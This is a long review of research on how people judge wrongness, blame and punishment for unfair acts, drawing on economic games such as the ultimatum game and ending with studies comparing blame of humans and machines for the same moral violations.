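|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The agent's beliefs mattered most for judgments of both wrongness and blame, but the outcome explained about seven times as much of the variation in blame as in wrongness. Cushman proposes that two processes produce these judgments. In one, people start with the act and consider the agent's mental state, and in the other, they start with the harm and look for whoever caused it. Judgments of wrongness depend on the first process, while judgments of blame and punishment depend on both.

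This account makes the odd prediction that people will blame someone less for a failed attempt at harm if the victim then gets hurt another way. Suppose Jenny tries to burn her partner, who lets go in time but then picks up another piece of hot metal and gets burned anyway. People blamed Jenny less in this case than when nobody got hurt, but rated her action only slightly less wrong. Cushman's explanation is that the burn makes people look for its cause, which clears Jenny. Without a burn, they have no cause to look for and judge her mainly by her intentions.

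Similarly, a hiring manager might try to exclude the group but fail because a colleague restores the applications. On Cushman's account, the attempt is about as wrong as a successful one but attracts less blame. If the company then cancels every vacancy, so that the applicants lose out anyway, blame should fall further. This is an extrapolation, because Cushman's scenarios involved injuries such as burns, broken ankles and poisoning, not unfair decisions.

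### What separates the three accounts

Kupfer and colleagues argue against Alicke that if a bad outcome upsets people and leads them to see worse intentions, it should raise judgments of wrongness as well as blame. This objection depends on outcomes affecting the two judgments differently, which Gaboriaud and colleagues did not clearly find in their French students.

Malle and his coauthors offer another explanation for why outcomes matter: observers take a worse outcome as a sign of greater carelessness. Kneer and Machery found in 2019 that this explains part of the effect. People did infer more negligence when the harm was severe, but they still favored harsher penalties after the researchers controlled for that inference. The remaining effect fits Cushman's account better. Severity seems to have a modest influence overall, though, since a 2000 review by Robbennolt found an average correlation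 of 0.17 between severity and blame.

The dispute with Alicke is mainly about what counts as bias. Malle and colleagues point out that a man hiding cocaine may well drive faster and less carefully than a man hiding a present, so his motive could be evidence about the accident. They also cite a study by Nadler and McDonnell in which oxygen tanks in a shed exploded and killed a teenager. Compared with an owner who ran a legitimate business, people blamed the owner more if he was a coach illegally giving the oxygen to his players, and less if he needed it for his sick daughter. Malle and colleagues argue that a general desire to blame cannot explain why people blamed the father less. But Alicke's model allows for this, since he also expects observers who approve of someone's behavior to exaggerate the excuses.

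Four studies by Monroe and Malle provide stronger evidence against a general desire to blame. When participants received new information after an initial judgment, they lowered their blame for mitigating facts as readily as they raised it for aggravating ones. But when Monroe and Malle studied strongly partisan Americans in 2019, they found that learning a violation was accidental or had a good reason reduced blame less for political opponents than for allies. People may therefore revise blame even-handedly in most cases, but not when they already dislike the accused.

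A better test would use information about the wrongdoer that is relevant to only one of the observer's questions. For example, evidence of a caring character might reasonably change what people think about a motive, but not about physical causation. If bad character led people to answer every question more harshly, that would suggest a desire to blame. Two studies by Nadler and colleagues found that character affected judgments of mental states but not of causation, which favors Malle's view. Alicke's cocaine experiment did find an effect on causation, so the question remains open. For now, the path model seems to better describe what people want to know, but Alicke's work gives good reason to doubt that they always apply the same standards to the answers.

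### Why unfairness raises questions about motive

Unfair decisions are often ambiguous, and Alicke expects ambiguity to increase bias. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* that employers weigh education, experience, skills and general fit, so a single rejection may reflect either prejudice or an honest view of the applicant. This is one reason hiring discrimination is hard to prove in court. Observers therefore look for clues to motive. For instance, people may be less likely to suspect sexism when a woman rejects a qualified woman, because they assume women are not prejudiced against other women.

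A long run of decisions provides more information than a single one. Suppose a fifth of a large pool of equally qualified applicants belong to an ethnic group, and the manager chooses people to interview at random. The probability that none of the n people chosen belongs to the group is about 0.8ⁿ, which is 11% for ten people but only about 0.1% for thirty, so bad luck soon becomes an implausible explanation.

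But ruling out luck doesn't prove ill will. The manager may have required everyone to live within five miles of the office without noticing that the group lives elsewhere. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan ruled out differences in qualifications by sending employers equivalent résumés under different names. Employers responded 50% more often to résumés with white-sounding names than to those with Black-sounding names. This is strong evidence of unequal treatment, but it doesn't show whether any particular employer meant to discriminate.

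In the path model, evidence of prejudice raises blame because it suggests that the manager intended to exclude the group and did so for a reason that most people would not accept as a justification. Intent also matters in judging favoritism, because a referee's wrong call may be a mistake or a deliberate favor to one team. Kupfer and colleagues report that people generally accept leniency towards family and friends, but find favoritism unacceptable when someone's role requires impartiality, as when a professor chooses between a relative and another student.

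Observers may also explain an unequal outcome by finding fault with the people who lost out. They might decide that the rejected applicants interviewed badly or lacked ambition, and so see no unfairness to blame anyone for. Alicke links victim blaming to the desire to believe the world is just. In *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, Niemi and Young (2014) suggest that such cases may be exceptions to standard models of blame.

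Motive is clearer in some kinds of unfairness than in others. An official can hardly take a bribe by accident, and someone who keeps $9 of a shared $10 presumably meant to. Experiments that use bribes or selfish splits may therefore be a poor guide to how people react to a suspicious pattern in hiring.

### Does intent matter equally for every foundation?

*When ignorance is no excuse* (Young and Saxe, 2011) reported that intent matters less when people judge purity violations, such as breaking taboos about food and sex, than when they judge harmful acts. One proposed explanation is that disgust evolved to protect people from contamination, and a contaminated person is dangerous whether or not they meant to break the taboo.

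FORRT's *When ignorance is no excuse*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one successful replication, from 2021. But Kupfer and colleagues describe more recent studies that matched the information about intent across the two kinds of act. Intent then mattered equally for both, including in Iran, where purity is an especially prominent concern. The original result seems repeatable, but the difference it found may come from how the scenarios conveyed intent.

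The importance of intent also varies between societies. In 2016, Barrett and colleagues compared Los Angeles and a rural community in Ukraine with eight small-scale societies that had dense kinship ties. People in Los Angeles and Ukraine paid more attention to mental states, but responses varied between scenarios in every society, so the difference is one of degree. The results suggest that the distinction between intentional and unintentional acts may matter less in some places than the path model implies.

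Very little of this research is about fairness. The studies of disgust compare purity with harm, and Barrett and colleagues did not set out to isolate fairness. However, in five studies published in 2003, Mikula found that judgments of injustice and blame depended on perceived causation, intention and justification, much as the path model predicts. In 2008, Kliemann and colleagues found that people thought selfish individuals had acted more intentionally than unselfish ones who did the same thing. Neither finding shows whether intent matters more for unfairness than for harm.

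### Anger and unfairness

Psychologists most often associate unfairness with anger. In 1999, Rozin, Haidt and colleagues proposed that people feel contempt at violations of community, anger at violations of autonomy and disgust at violations of divinity, which are Shweder's three ethics. Maninger and Shank describe this idea as a predecessor of moral foundations theory.

The match between emotions and ethics only partly applies to the foundations. The ethic of autonomy covers harm as well as justice, so anger is not specific to unfairness. Moral foundations theory also links anger to both care and fairness. Someone's anger at the manager is therefore poor evidence of which foundation they think the manager violated.

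Anger often accompanies blame, but researchers disagree about which comes first. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that anger depends on intent because it follows from a moral judgment. Horror does not depend on intent in this way, since seeing a stabbing is horrifying whether or not it was deliberate. Alicke puts emotional reactions earlier in the process of blaming.

These views are easier to reconcile if the feeling changes as people learn more. A rejected applicant may be upset by the list of interviewees, but become angry with the manager only after hearing that the manager joked about the group. Malle and colleagues allow for this sequence, in which an early negative feeling takes on a more definite meaning once people know who acted and why.

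Anger can have consequences even when blame is uncertain. Bigman and colleagues cite research in which moral outrage motivated people to punish unfair behavior and take collective action, and they note that discrimination can lead the public to boycott a company. They also note that psychologists disagree about whether moral outrage differs from other kinds of anger.

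## Do concerns about fairness make people blame wrongdoers more?

In laboratory games, many people give up their own money to punish someone who took an unfairly large share, even when the two will never meet. They punish much less when a computer or a roll of dice produced the same shares, so they seem to be reacting to the person's choice as well as to the loss.

These games show how people respond to unfair acts. There is much less evidence on whether people who care more about fairness blame wrongdoers more. Researchers study that separate question mainly with questionnaires.

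### Turning down free money

The economist Werner Güth and two colleagues published the first ultimatum game experiments in 1982. In the game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept or reject the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Güth has said the idea came from his interest in fairness, which he wanted to analyze with game theory.

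In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Fehr and Schmidt pooled 875 offers from nine experiments. About 71% of the offers were between 40% and 50% of the pot, and fewer than 4% were below 20%. If both players cared only about money, the proposer would offer as little as possible, because the responder would take any positive offer. Offers followed roughly the same pattern even in an Indonesian experiment where the pot was worth three months' income.

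A selfish proposer who fears rejection will also offer a lot, so a generous offer doesn't prove that the proposer is fair-minded. Offers fall in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse. About 20% of players gave nothing in one such experiment, and about 40% did in another. The responder's decision is more informative because it ends the game, leaving nothing to gain later from rejecting a stranger's $2 offer. Yet responders reject offers of around 20% about half the time.

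### A price on inequality

Fehr and Schmidt explain these rejections by assuming that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them most when they are the ones who have less. With two players, the utility of player i is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here xᵢ is the player's own money and xⱼ is the other player's. α is how much utility the player loses for each dollar they are behind, and β is how much they lose for each dollar they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, and that β is at least 0 but less than 1. Someone with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead, which seems implausible.

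Suppose the pot is $10 and the proposer offers $2, keeping $8. The responder would be $6 behind, so accepting is worth 2 − 6α. Rejecting is worth 0 because both players get nothing. The responder therefore rejects the offer if α is greater than 1/3. More generally, a responder rejects any share of the pot smaller than α/(1 + 2α). Someone with an α of 1 wants at least a third, and nobody rejects an equal split, however high their α.

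To match the results of ultimatum games, Fehr and Schmidt suggested that about 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% an α of 0.5, 30% an α of 1 and 10% an α of 4. With that distribution, 70% of responders would refuse the $2, rather more than actually do. They meant the distribution only as an approximation, and they describe their own test of it as crude.

The model defines an equal split as fair, which suits laboratory experiments where nobody has earned the money. If the proposer had worked for the $10, the model would need a different reference point.

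The formula doesn't depend on who made the offer. Accepting is worth 2 − 6α whether the proposer chose the split or drew it at random. A rejection could therefore mean that the responder hates getting less than the proposer or is punishing the proposer for being greedy. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that α could stand for either motive, since people usually infer bad intentions from unequal shares. To separate the two motives, researchers have to keep the shares the same and change how the split is decided.

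### Offers from people, computers and chance

In a 1995 ultimatum game study, Sally Blount told some responders that another participant had chosen the offer and others that chance had set it. In both conditions, another participant would keep the rest of the $10. The smallest offer that responders would accept averaged $2.91 when a person had chosen and $1.20 when chance had. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, the first threshold implies an α of about 0.70 and the second about 0.16. If α measured only a dislike of being behind, it should have been the same in both conditions.

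Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, point out two weaknesses in Blount's design. Unlike responders who faced a random offer, those who faced a human proposer also had to decide what they would offer as proposers, before they knew which role they would get. Imagining themselves as proposers might have changed what they demanded as responders. In another of Blount's conditions, the experimenters wrote the offers themselves and let participants believe that they came from other people, but some participants may have guessed that they didn't.

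In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey and colleagues (2003) scanned the brains of 19 responders, who each met ten supposed partners and then received ten offers from them and ten from a computer. The two sets of offers were identical. Half were equal splits of $10, and the rest gave the responder $3, $2 or $1. Participants accepted every equal split, but they rejected offers of $2 and $1 significantly more often when they thought a person had made them. Each participant saw only two offers of each of these sizes from each source, which gives just 38 decisions per condition.

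The anterior insula, a brain region that other studies have linked to anger and disgust, was also more active when unfair offers came from people than when the same offers came from the computer. Participants with stronger activity there rejected more of the unfair human offers, with a correlation of about 0.45 for the right anterior insula. This fits the idea that anger drives rejection, but the region also responds to pain, hunger and thirst, so its activity can't establish that someone is angry, let alone that they blame the proposer.

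Using a computer as the comparison also has another problem. If a responder accepts a person's proposal to keep $8, that person gets the money, but nobody gets the $8 when the proposal comes from a computer. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, the responder then has no richer player to compare themselves with, so accepting is worth the full $2. A responder who cared only about who ends up with what, and not about intentions, would still reject the person's offer and accept the computer's. In a cleaner test, a person still gains from an unequal split but did not choose it, as in Blount's chance condition and Falk and colleagues' own experiment.

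### Taking by choice and taking by dice

Falk and colleagues used a game in which players can help or harm each other. Players A and B each start with 12 points, and each point is worth one Swiss franc. A can take up to 6 points from B or give B up to 6, and the experimenter triples any gift. B can then reward or punish A, and each point B spends on punishment takes three from A.

The 112 participants were students in Zurich. In one condition, A chose the move. In the other, the experimenter chose it by rolling two ten-sided dice in front of B, with odds that matched the choices of real players in an earlier experiment. Falk and colleagues matched the odds because people might also resent unfair dice. B knew the odds in both conditions and stated in advance how they would respond to every possible move.

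If A takes 6 points, A has 18 and B has 6. Each point that B spends on punishment narrows the gap by 2, so in the Fehr-Schmidt model B punishes if 2α is greater than 1, meaning that α exceeds 1/2. This applies equally to choices and dice. The results were very different:

| Response of player B | A chose the move | Dice selected the move |
|---|---|---|
| Average cut in A's income after A took 6 points | 8.09 points | 1.43 points |
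| Average reward after A gave 6 points | 6.55 points | 1.39 points |
| Share who punished at least one taking move | 55% | 22% |
| Share who never rewarded or punished | 0% | 30% |

When dice selected the move, at least three quarters of the B players did not punish A for taking 6 points. Intentions clearly mattered, but so did outcomes, since across all the moves B players still responded somewhat more harshly when the dice left them worse off. Falk and colleagues conclude that a good model must include both people's dislike of unequal outcomes and their response to intentions.

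One possible flaw is that B players had to imagine each move instead of experiencing it. A referee suggested that people might get angry about bad luck only when it happens, in which case the experiment would exaggerate the importance of intentions.

In another experiment, published in 2003, Falk and his colleagues always had a person choose the offer but varied the alternatives. The proposer could offer 2 points out of 10 or choose one other option. Among responders, 44% rejected the 2 points when the alternative was an equal split, but only 9% did when the alternative was to offer nothing. The offer was the same in both cases, but choosing it revealed something different about the proposer. Similarly, an observer would think worse of a hiring manager who had passed over a strong candidate from the excluded group than of one who had no such applicant.

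### Punishing people for bad luck

The dice in the Zurich game left player A no choice, but people often have partial control over an outcome, for example when they delegate an unfair choice or take a risk that might hurt another person. Cushman and colleagues studied this in 2009 with a "trembling hand" game. Player 1 divided $10 by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. One die usually produced a selfish split, one a fair split and one a generous split, but each could produce any of the three. Player 2 saw both the choice of die and the outcome, and could then add to or subtract from Player 1's earnings.

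The roll had a substantial effect on how Player 2 responded, so Player 2 was not judging intentions alone. Players who picked the fair die but rolled a selfish result did worse than those who rolled a fair one. The choice of die also mattered, mainly because people punished selfish choices. Control conditions suggested that people punish accidental losses when the other player had at least some control over the allocation.

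This result fits Cushman's earlier finding that outcomes have a large effect on punishment. It also limits what can be concluded from the other games. People are lenient towards someone who only benefits from chance, but they may punish someone just for making a choice, even a fair one.

### Punishment by people with nothing at stake

A responder who rejects a $2 offer in the ultimatum game may be retaliating for a personal slight. Moral judgment is supposed to extend to acts that affect other people. In *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004), Fehr and Fischbacher tested whether people also punish such acts.

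In their first experiment, with 66 students, player A had 100 points and could give up to 50 to player B, who had none. Player C had 50 points and could spend them to reduce A's income, with each point spent taking three from A. C had nothing to gain from this. The instructions used the term "deduction points" and never mentioned punishment.

About 60% of the C players punished A at almost every level of giving below an equal split. When A gave nothing, C spent 14 points on average, which reduced A's total by 42 points. For every 10 points that A held back, A lost about 8.4 to punishment, so A still ended up slightly better off by being selfish. The B players had expected slightly harsher punishment than the C players gave.

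Victims punish more than bystanders. In another experiment, with 92 students, recipients spent about 4.5 points for every 10 that the other player held back from them, while bystanders spent about 2.1. Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, also found that bystanders punished less. They add that selfishness may have remained profitable in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment only because it had a single bystander, and that modest penalties from several people could make it unprofitable.

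Envy could explain some of this, since C had 50 points and a player who gave nothing had 100. Fehr and Fischbacher's version of the prisoner's dilemma is more helpful. Two players each had 10 points and could either keep them or pass them to the other, in which case the experimenter tripled them. A third player watched and could punish. When only one player kept their points, 46% of observers punished that player. When both did, 21% of observers punished them, although the observers were already better off than either player. Envy cannot explain that, but the penalties were small, averaging about 0.6 points compared with 3.4 when only one player kept their points.

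The difference between the two cases also suggests that bystanders judge the same act differently depending on context. Keeping the points is a worse offense against someone who has just been generous, which fits the old idea of fairness as reciprocity.

Critics doubt that this behavior is as selfless as it looks. *Do humans really punish altruistically* points out that the victim usually learns what the bystander did, so bystanders may punish to look like good partners or like people others should not cross. In one experiment, observers of unfair treatment punished it significantly less when the researchers assured them that nobody would see their decision. The article also questions having people state in advance how they would punish in every possible case. Fehr and Fischbacher acknowledge that this may dampen emotions, but they consider it an open question whether it changes what people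 do.

### How much punishment varies between societies

Most of these participants were students in rich countries. For *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), Henrich and colleagues ran ultimatum and third-party punishment games with 1,762 adults in 15 populations on five continents. In every population, some people were willing to pay to punish, and they became more willing as the shares became more unequal. But the amount of punishment varied greatly. In four populations, including the Maragoli in Kenya and people in rural Missouri, more than 60% of responders rejected very low offers, while in others few did. Populations that punished more were also more altruistic.

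In six of the 14 non-student populations, some responders also rejected offers of more than half the pot. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people reject offers because they blame the proposer for being unfair to them. These responders could hardly have been punishing greed, since the split favored them. They may have disliked being ahead or been wary of owing a favor.

The Psychologist reported a different concern from the psychologist John Tooby. He argued that our ancestors lived in small groups where everybody knew each other, so they would rarely have had a chance to punish anyone anonymously, and evolution could not have shaped a response to that situation. If so, people in the laboratory may be acting on habits suited to situations where others usually find out. The games would still be evidence of how people treat cheats, but weaker evidence that people evolved a desire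 to punish at a loss to themselves.

Later research supports both the common pattern and the variation. ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) describes a study of children aged 4 to 14 in six societies that found similarities in how third-party punishment develops and how social norms influence it. The more recent *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, by Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, links differences in punishment to people's social and ecological conditions. A result from Zurich may therefore be a good guide to the direction of people's reactions elsewhere but not to their strength.

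### Why punishment is not a measure of blame

None of these experiments relied on participants reporting how much they blamed anyone. Researchers infer blame from punishment, but people can blame someone without punishing them, or punish them for other reasons.

People can blame the proposer without punishing them. Two responders may be equally disgusted by an offer of $2, but one accepts it because they need the bus fare. Punishing costs money in these games, so how much people punish depends on their budget and on how much the other player loses for each dollar they spend, as well as on their opinion of that player. Blaming someone usually costs much less. An observer who would not pay anything to have the hiring manager dismissed can still hold the manager fully at fault.

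People can also punish without blaming. In the Zurich experiment, 22% of the B players punished player A even when dice had made A's choice. They could see that A had done nothing, so they were probably trying to reduce the inequality. This is one reason to count only the difference in punishment between the two conditions, not all of it, as evidence of something like blame.

People can reject an unfair offer without meaning to punish the proposer. In the impunity game, the proposer keeps their share whatever the responder does, so a responder who refuses the money loses only their own share. Yamagishi and colleagues reported in 2009 that about 40% of participants still refused unfair offers. They may have wanted to protect their dignity, or to avoid seeming to approve of the split. Some rejections in the ordinary ultimatum game presumably have the same motives, but these would not explain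 why rejections are rarer when the proposer had no better option.

The games could easily be improved by asking players, before they decide what to do, to rate how unfair the split was and how much they blame the other player. If the dice lowered blame but not perceived unfairness, the results would fit the distinction between judging an act and judging an actor. If the dice lowered both, people may not consider an unequal result unfair unless someone chose it.

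### Do people who value fairness blame perpetrators more?

Moral foundations theory seems to imply that concerns about fairness make people blame wrongdoers more. If the manager's treatment of an ethnic group violates a norm that one observer values highly and another barely cares about, the first should be more upset and, other things being equal, blame the manager more. Little research has tested this directly.

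The closest evidence comes from research on how people judge victims. In 2016, Laura Niemi and Liane Young published four studies in which a total of 994 participants completed the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* and judged victims of sexual and other violent crimes. People who scored higher on the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) were more likely to see victims as contaminated, hold them responsible and blame them. They also paid less attention to the perpetrator. These relationships remained after the researchers controlled for political views and belief in a just world.

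People who scored higher on care and fairness were more inclined to see victims as injured than as tainted. But Niemi and Young combined the two foundations into a single score, and the old fairness scale partly reflects compassion, so the result may have little to do with fairness. The crimes were also acts of violence, not cheating or discrimination. The studies therefore offer better evidence that binding values increase blame of victims than that fairness increases blame of perpetrators.

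Niemi and Young also varied the wording of a story about an assault. In some versions, the perpetrator was the subject of most sentences, as in "Dan forced Lisa", and in others the victim was. Participants blamed the victim less when the perpetrator was the subject. Because the researchers assigned the wording at random, they could conclude that it changed people's judgments. They couldn't conclude the same about moral values, which they had not assigned.

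Justice sensitivity may be a more suitable trait to study than a fairness score. It is the tendency to notice injustice and react strongly to it, whereas the fairness questionnaire measures what people consider relevant in principle. Manfred Schmitt and his colleagues measure justice sensitivity from the perspectives of a victim, an observer, a beneficiary and a perpetrator of injustice.

In 2005, Gollwitzer and colleagues found that people sensitive to injustice against others tended to behave more prosocially, while those mainly sensitive to injustice against themselves tended towards antisocial behavior. Someone who is furious about losing $3 in a game may not care that a manager excluded strangers. A study that uses a single score for justice sensitivity could therefore miss a relationship with blame or find one that applies only to personal grievances.

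Lotz and colleagues reported in 2011 that justice-sensitive bystanders in games were more willing to spend their own money to punish an unfair division. This links the trait to third-party punishment, but it has the same limitation as the other games. Yoder and Decety asked about blame in a 2014 brain-imaging study. Participants watched short videos of good and bad acts, such as dropping money into a beggar's cup or kicking the cup away, and rated how much praise or blame the actor deserved. Justice sensitivity was related to activity in brain regions involved in understanding other people's minds and tracking goals, and activity in those regions predicted the ratings. This connects the trait to blame only indirectly, and kicking a beggar's cup is at least as cruel as it is unfair.

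### Correlation and cause

If a large survey found that people with high fairness scores blame the hiring manager more, caring about fairness might be the cause, but there would be at least three other explanations. Some people choose high numbers on any scale, whether it measures values or blame. Compassion or political views could raise both scores. And recently experiencing discrimination might make someone both value fairness more and judge the manager more harshly.

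Experiments avoid these problems by changing how much people are thinking about fairness. Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young included experiments like this in a 2013 set of five studies on whistleblowing. Reporting a colleague who steals is fair to everyone else but disloyal to the colleague. The first study was correlational and found that people who valued fairness more relative to loyalty were more willing to report wrongdoing. In two further studies, participants wrote a short essay on the importance of either fairness or loyalty, and those who wrote about fairness were then more willing to report wrongdoing.

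In the fourth study, people who recalled a time when they had reported someone tended to mention fairness, while those who recalled keeping quiet tended to mention loyalty, although either group may have been justifying its decision afterwards. The last study measured real behavior by having workers in an online marketplace write one of the two essays and then giving them a chance to report another worker for doing a poor job. Those who had written about fairness were more likely to report the worker.

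These experiments are the best evidence that a concern with fairness can cause people to act against wrongdoers, but they leave two gaps. First, they compared essays about fairness with essays about loyalty, so the difference may have arisen only because the loyalty essays made people more protective. Second, they measured reporting, which is different from blame. Someone can fully blame a colleague for theft but stay silent out of loyalty, or report an accounting error out of conscientiousness without blaming anyone.

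A direct test would randomly assign people to write about fairness, care or an unrelated subject, then have them rate both how wrong the manager's decisions were and how much the manager was to blame. It should also vary whether the manager meant to exclude the group. Concern with fairness could well increase blame for deliberate discrimination but reduce it for an honest mistake, because people who value fairness may also want to be fair to the accused.

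## Are humans blamed more than machines for breaking the same moral norm?

When people read about a human or a machine breaking the same moral norm, they usually blame the human more. The gap is clear across the moral foundations as a whole, but less certain for unfairness alone. Punishment games can't measure the gap because the players don't rate blame. Maninger and Shank came closer to measuring it. They wrote pairs of scenarios in which a human and an artificial agent commit the same violation, and asked about wrongness and blame separately.

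### Rewriting the scenarios

Maninger and Shank started with the Moral Foundations Vignettes. They left out scenarios that a machine could not plausibly act out, such as a boy laughing at his brother for getting dumped by his girlfriend. In the others, they replaced the person with an artificial agent, such as a robot, a website or a decision-making program. They tested the rewritten scenarios on 19 people and kept the best three for each of the five original foundations and for liberty.

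Replacing the person with a machine often meant changing the story. In one of the original fairness scenarios, a tenant bribes a landlord to get an apartment repainted first. A phone's automated assistant has no apartment, so in the new version it bribes a contractor to receive service first. If people judge the tenant and the assistant differently, the reason could be either the type of actor or the difference between the bribes.

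For their second study, Maninger and Shank therefore translated the scenarios back. They replaced each machine with a human and kept the other changes. The fairness scenarios then looked like this:

| Scenario | Artificial agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe | A phone's automated assistant bribes a contractor to be served first | A personal assistant does the same |
| Judge | An automated judge takes a criminal case although the defendant's company programmed it | A judge takes the case although they used to work for the defendant's company |
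| Referee | A robot referee makes bad calls that help its favored team | A referee intentionally makes bad calls that help their favored team |
| Election | An automated voting booth makes it easier to vote for one party | A polling place volunteer does the same |

The election scenario began as a violation of liberty, in which a man tells his fiancée to switch to his political party. Maninger and Shank moved it to the fairness category because the machine version was so clearly about fairness.

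The human and machine versions of these scenarios match closely but not perfectly. The referee scenario describes "a robot referee making bad calls" in the machine version but "a referee intentionally making bad calls" in the human version, even though participants also had to judge intention. The judges also differ, because the human once worked for the company while the machine was programmed by it, which is a closer tie.

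All four scenarios involve bribery or partiality. None is about a selfish split or the exclusion of an ethnic group, so they are only indirect evidence about the hiring manager and the hiring algorithm.

### What a matched comparison changes

The first study had 135 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each rated six violations by artificial agents, one per moral foundation. Maninger and Shank compared these ratings with those that other people had given the original human scenarios several years earlier. The human violations were rated slightly more wrong on average (3.60 versus 3.37 on a five-point scale), but the ratings for unfairness did not differ significantly.

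Participants also chose which moral norm each act violated. About 92% of the earlier raters had classified the human fairness scenarios as unfair, compared with 67% of those who read the machine versions, so people seem to have trouble seeing a machine's behavior as unfair.

The second study suggests otherwise. Its 281 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, were randomly assigned to read either human or machine scenarios. With the wording matched, 77% classified the human acts as unfair and 71% classified the machine acts as unfair, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the original gap probably came from rewriting the stories or from comparing different groups of people.

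### Equally wrong, but less to blame

In the second study, participants again found unfair acts almost equally wrong on average, whether a human or a machine committed them. The t statistic (the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error) was only 0.129, and it would have to be about 2 to be significant in a study of this size. A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that the averages are identical.

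Unfairness was also the type of violation that participants rated most wrong when artificial agents committed it, with an average wrongness of 3.94 out of 5. For humans, they rated harm most wrong, at 4.12.

The other ratings were much further apart. These figures cover all the foundations:

| Rating | Humans | Artificial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act (five-point scale) | 3.56 | 3.41 |
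| Blame for the actor (five-point scale) | 3.88 | 2.34 |
| Ability to change the outcome (four-point scale) | 3.60 | 2.01 |
| Share of acts that participants considered intentional | 81.7% | 44.2% |

The gap between humans and machines was about ten times as large for blame as for wrongness. This supports the distinction between judging an act and judging an actor, and fits the path model of blame. People blame a machine less if it seems unable to do otherwise, even when they condemn the act.

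Participants still considered over two fifths of the machines' violations intentional, so they didn't treat the machines as mere objects.

Maninger and Shank tested the blame gap for all the foundations together and did not report a separate test for unfairness. The difference between 3.88 and 2.34 is therefore strong evidence that people blame humans more than machines for moral violations in general, but weaker evidence that they do so for unfair acts.

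### Comparing actors with the same ability and intentions

Maninger and Shank also used regression to estimate how much blame depended on whether the actor was a machine or a human, holding constant the ratings of ability, intention, reasons, responsibility and wrongness. Machines still received slightly less blame than humans across all foundations (β = −0.072), but slightly more for unfairness (β = 0.126).

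The coefficient β is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. About half of the ratings concerned machines, so a β of 0.126 means that a machine received about a quarter of a standard deviation more blame than a human with the same ratings.

Given this result, robots could still get much less blame than humans before the adjustment for perceived ability. Suppose each point of perceived ability adds 0.8 points of blame, and being a robot adds 0.3. If people rate a human referee's ability at 3.6 and a robot's at 2.0, the robot gets 1.28 points less blame for its lower ability and 0.3 more for being a robot. That is 0.98 points less than the human overall, even though people are harsher on robots of equal ability. The 0.8 and 0.3 are invented, but the two ability ratings are close to the averages in the study.

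The adjusted figure is rather hypothetical. It compares a robot with a human who seems equally able to change the outcome and equally likely to have intended it, and the study contained few such pairs. On average, participants rated the humans as nearly fully able to change the outcome, but placed the machines only about a third of the way up the scale. The adjusted figure therefore depends on the assumption that ability affects blame in a regular way across that gap.

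Another difficulty is that participants rated blame before they rated ability and intention. Alicke's work suggests that people who have already blamed someone may exaggerate that person's control to justify the blame, so low ability ratings could partly result from low blame. The regression can't distinguish this from the causal order in the path model.

### Which ratings mattered more for machines

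In a second set of regressions, Maninger and Shank let each rating have a different effect for humans and machines. According to their table, four things about unfairness differed, one of them only marginally:

- The more wrong an unfair act seemed, the more people blamed the actor, but this link was much weaker for machines (−0.539).
- Seeing the act as intentional raised blame more for machines than for humans (0.275).
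- A good reason lowered blame less for machines (0.174).
- A responsibility to act differently may have raised blame more for machines, but the evidence was weak (0.116).

Ability had about the same effect for both kinds of actor (−0.016).

The result for intention may reflect the scenarios more than anything about machines. If nearly everyone agrees that the human referee acted intentionally, differences in perceived intention can't explain much of the variation in how people blame him. Participants disagreed more about whether machines intended anything, so perceived intention could explain more of the variation in how they blamed machines.

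The article's abstract is probably mistaken in stating that blame depends more on ability and intention when the agent is a machine, for every foundation except harm. In the table, the coefficient for ability is negative for all six foundations, meaning that ability counted for less with machines, though the difference was not always significant. Intention counted for significantly more with machines only for unfairness. The main text agrees with the table.

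A more serious problem is that the table lists 378 ratings of betrayal and 280 of unfairness. There can be at most 281 ratings of betrayal, because each of the 281 participants rated one breach of loyalty. The numbers would make sense if they were swapped, because participants who saw the election scenario rated two unfair acts.

Either the two counts are swapped or the two columns of results are. If only the counts are wrong, the findings for unfairness stand. If the columns are wrong, machines received slightly less blame than humans for unfairness after the adjustment (β = −0.119), and intention and reasons worked in much the same way for both. The main text uses the same labels as the table, so it doesn't show which error occurred. Until someone checks the original data, the finding that people are harsher on equally able machines for unfairness deserves little weight. The averages for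 blame, ability and intention across all foundations don't depend on the labels.

### Why fairness differs from loyalty and authority

Maninger and Shank expected some foundations to apply to machines more easily than others. They borrowed a distinction from philosophy between agent-neutral wrongs, which are wrong because of their outcome, and agent-relative wrongs, which break a particular actor's obligation. They put harm, unfairness and degradation in the first category, and betrayal, subversion and oppression in the second. For example, a machine must owe a group some loyalty to betray it, but needs no such tie to rig a game.

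In the second study, the results matched this prediction for some foundations:

| Foundation | Was the human's act rated more wrong? | Share who saw a breach of this foundation (human) | Share who saw a breach of this foundation (machine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Yes | 69.0% | 64.7% |
| Fairness | No | 76.6% | 71.4% |
| Loyalty | No | 49.0% | 44.1% |
| Authority | Yes | 56.4% | 20.7% |
| Sanctity | Marginally | 50.3% | 42.6% |
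| Liberty | No | 52.7% | 34.4% |

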